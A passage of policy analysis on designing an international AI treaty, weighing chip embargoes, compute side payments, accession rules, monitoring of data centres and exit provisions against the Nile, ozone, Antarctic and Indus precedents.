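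*Penalties* that restrict the chip supply could be unusually effective, because so few companies can make the most advanced products. But restrictions also encourage their targets to develop other sources. China is already building its own supply chain, and each year of restrictions gives it and others more reason to invest. By contrast, Japanese fish buyers did not become less important to Belize when they refused its tuna. A chip embargo may stop working after several years, so it would be most useful for bringing states into an agreement that offers them enough to stay.

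Access to computing power is the obvious *side payment*. Members could give it to poorer states at modest cost, and the leaders of those states said at Bridgetown that they want it. If the chips stay in supervised data centres, the gift adds little to the danger. But a government that relies on a data centre abroad has to trust its owner to keep the service running during a dispute. If it receives the chips themselves, it may keep them after leaving the agreement. The ozone fund did not face this problem, since equipment for making harmless refrigerants is no use for making harmful ones in secret.

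*Accession rights* should be easier to grant than they were on the Nile. Egypt would have had to give up water for Ethiopia to get a share, whereas a newcomer to an AI agreement makes the existing members safer, so they have good reason to let it in quickly. The draft is open to new members but leaves control with the Executive Council, which may admit states with significant power or leverage over AI development. In Antarctica, states earned votes by building research stations. If states could earn a seat on this council by building up compute, the treaty would reward the activity it is meant to restrain. Seats for regions or for states without large AI industries would avoid that, though the United States and China might refuse to let such states block their decisions.

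*Monitoring* would help members more in AI than in most of the earlier cases, because a violation could be quick and its effects irreversible. The studies of river treaties found that exchanging information was among the more useful provisions, and large data centres are about as easy to see as dams. But members of a river treaty can discover a breach late and still repair the damage, and the ozone layer survived CFC-11 violations that went unreported for about five years. In AI, a delay of even a few months could be too long if the violation produced a system that nobody could control. Monitoring must therefore be better than in those treaties, and it would cover technology that governments and companies guard more closely.

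Finally, *exit rules* have to satisfy both states that want to be able to leave and states that fear others will. A right to leave makes it easier for a great power to sign, particularly when an outsider might overtake it. But it also lets a member prepare in secret, give notice and start training with its chips intact. The draft treaty would require a departing state to surrender its chips first. That would work with a small country, but the United States or China would be unlikely to comply, just as India has ignored a court's ruling that the Indus treaty could not be suspended. Scher and colleagues mention stronger devices, including switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's data centres. A government would have to trust its rival a great deal to install one, since the rival could use it at any time.
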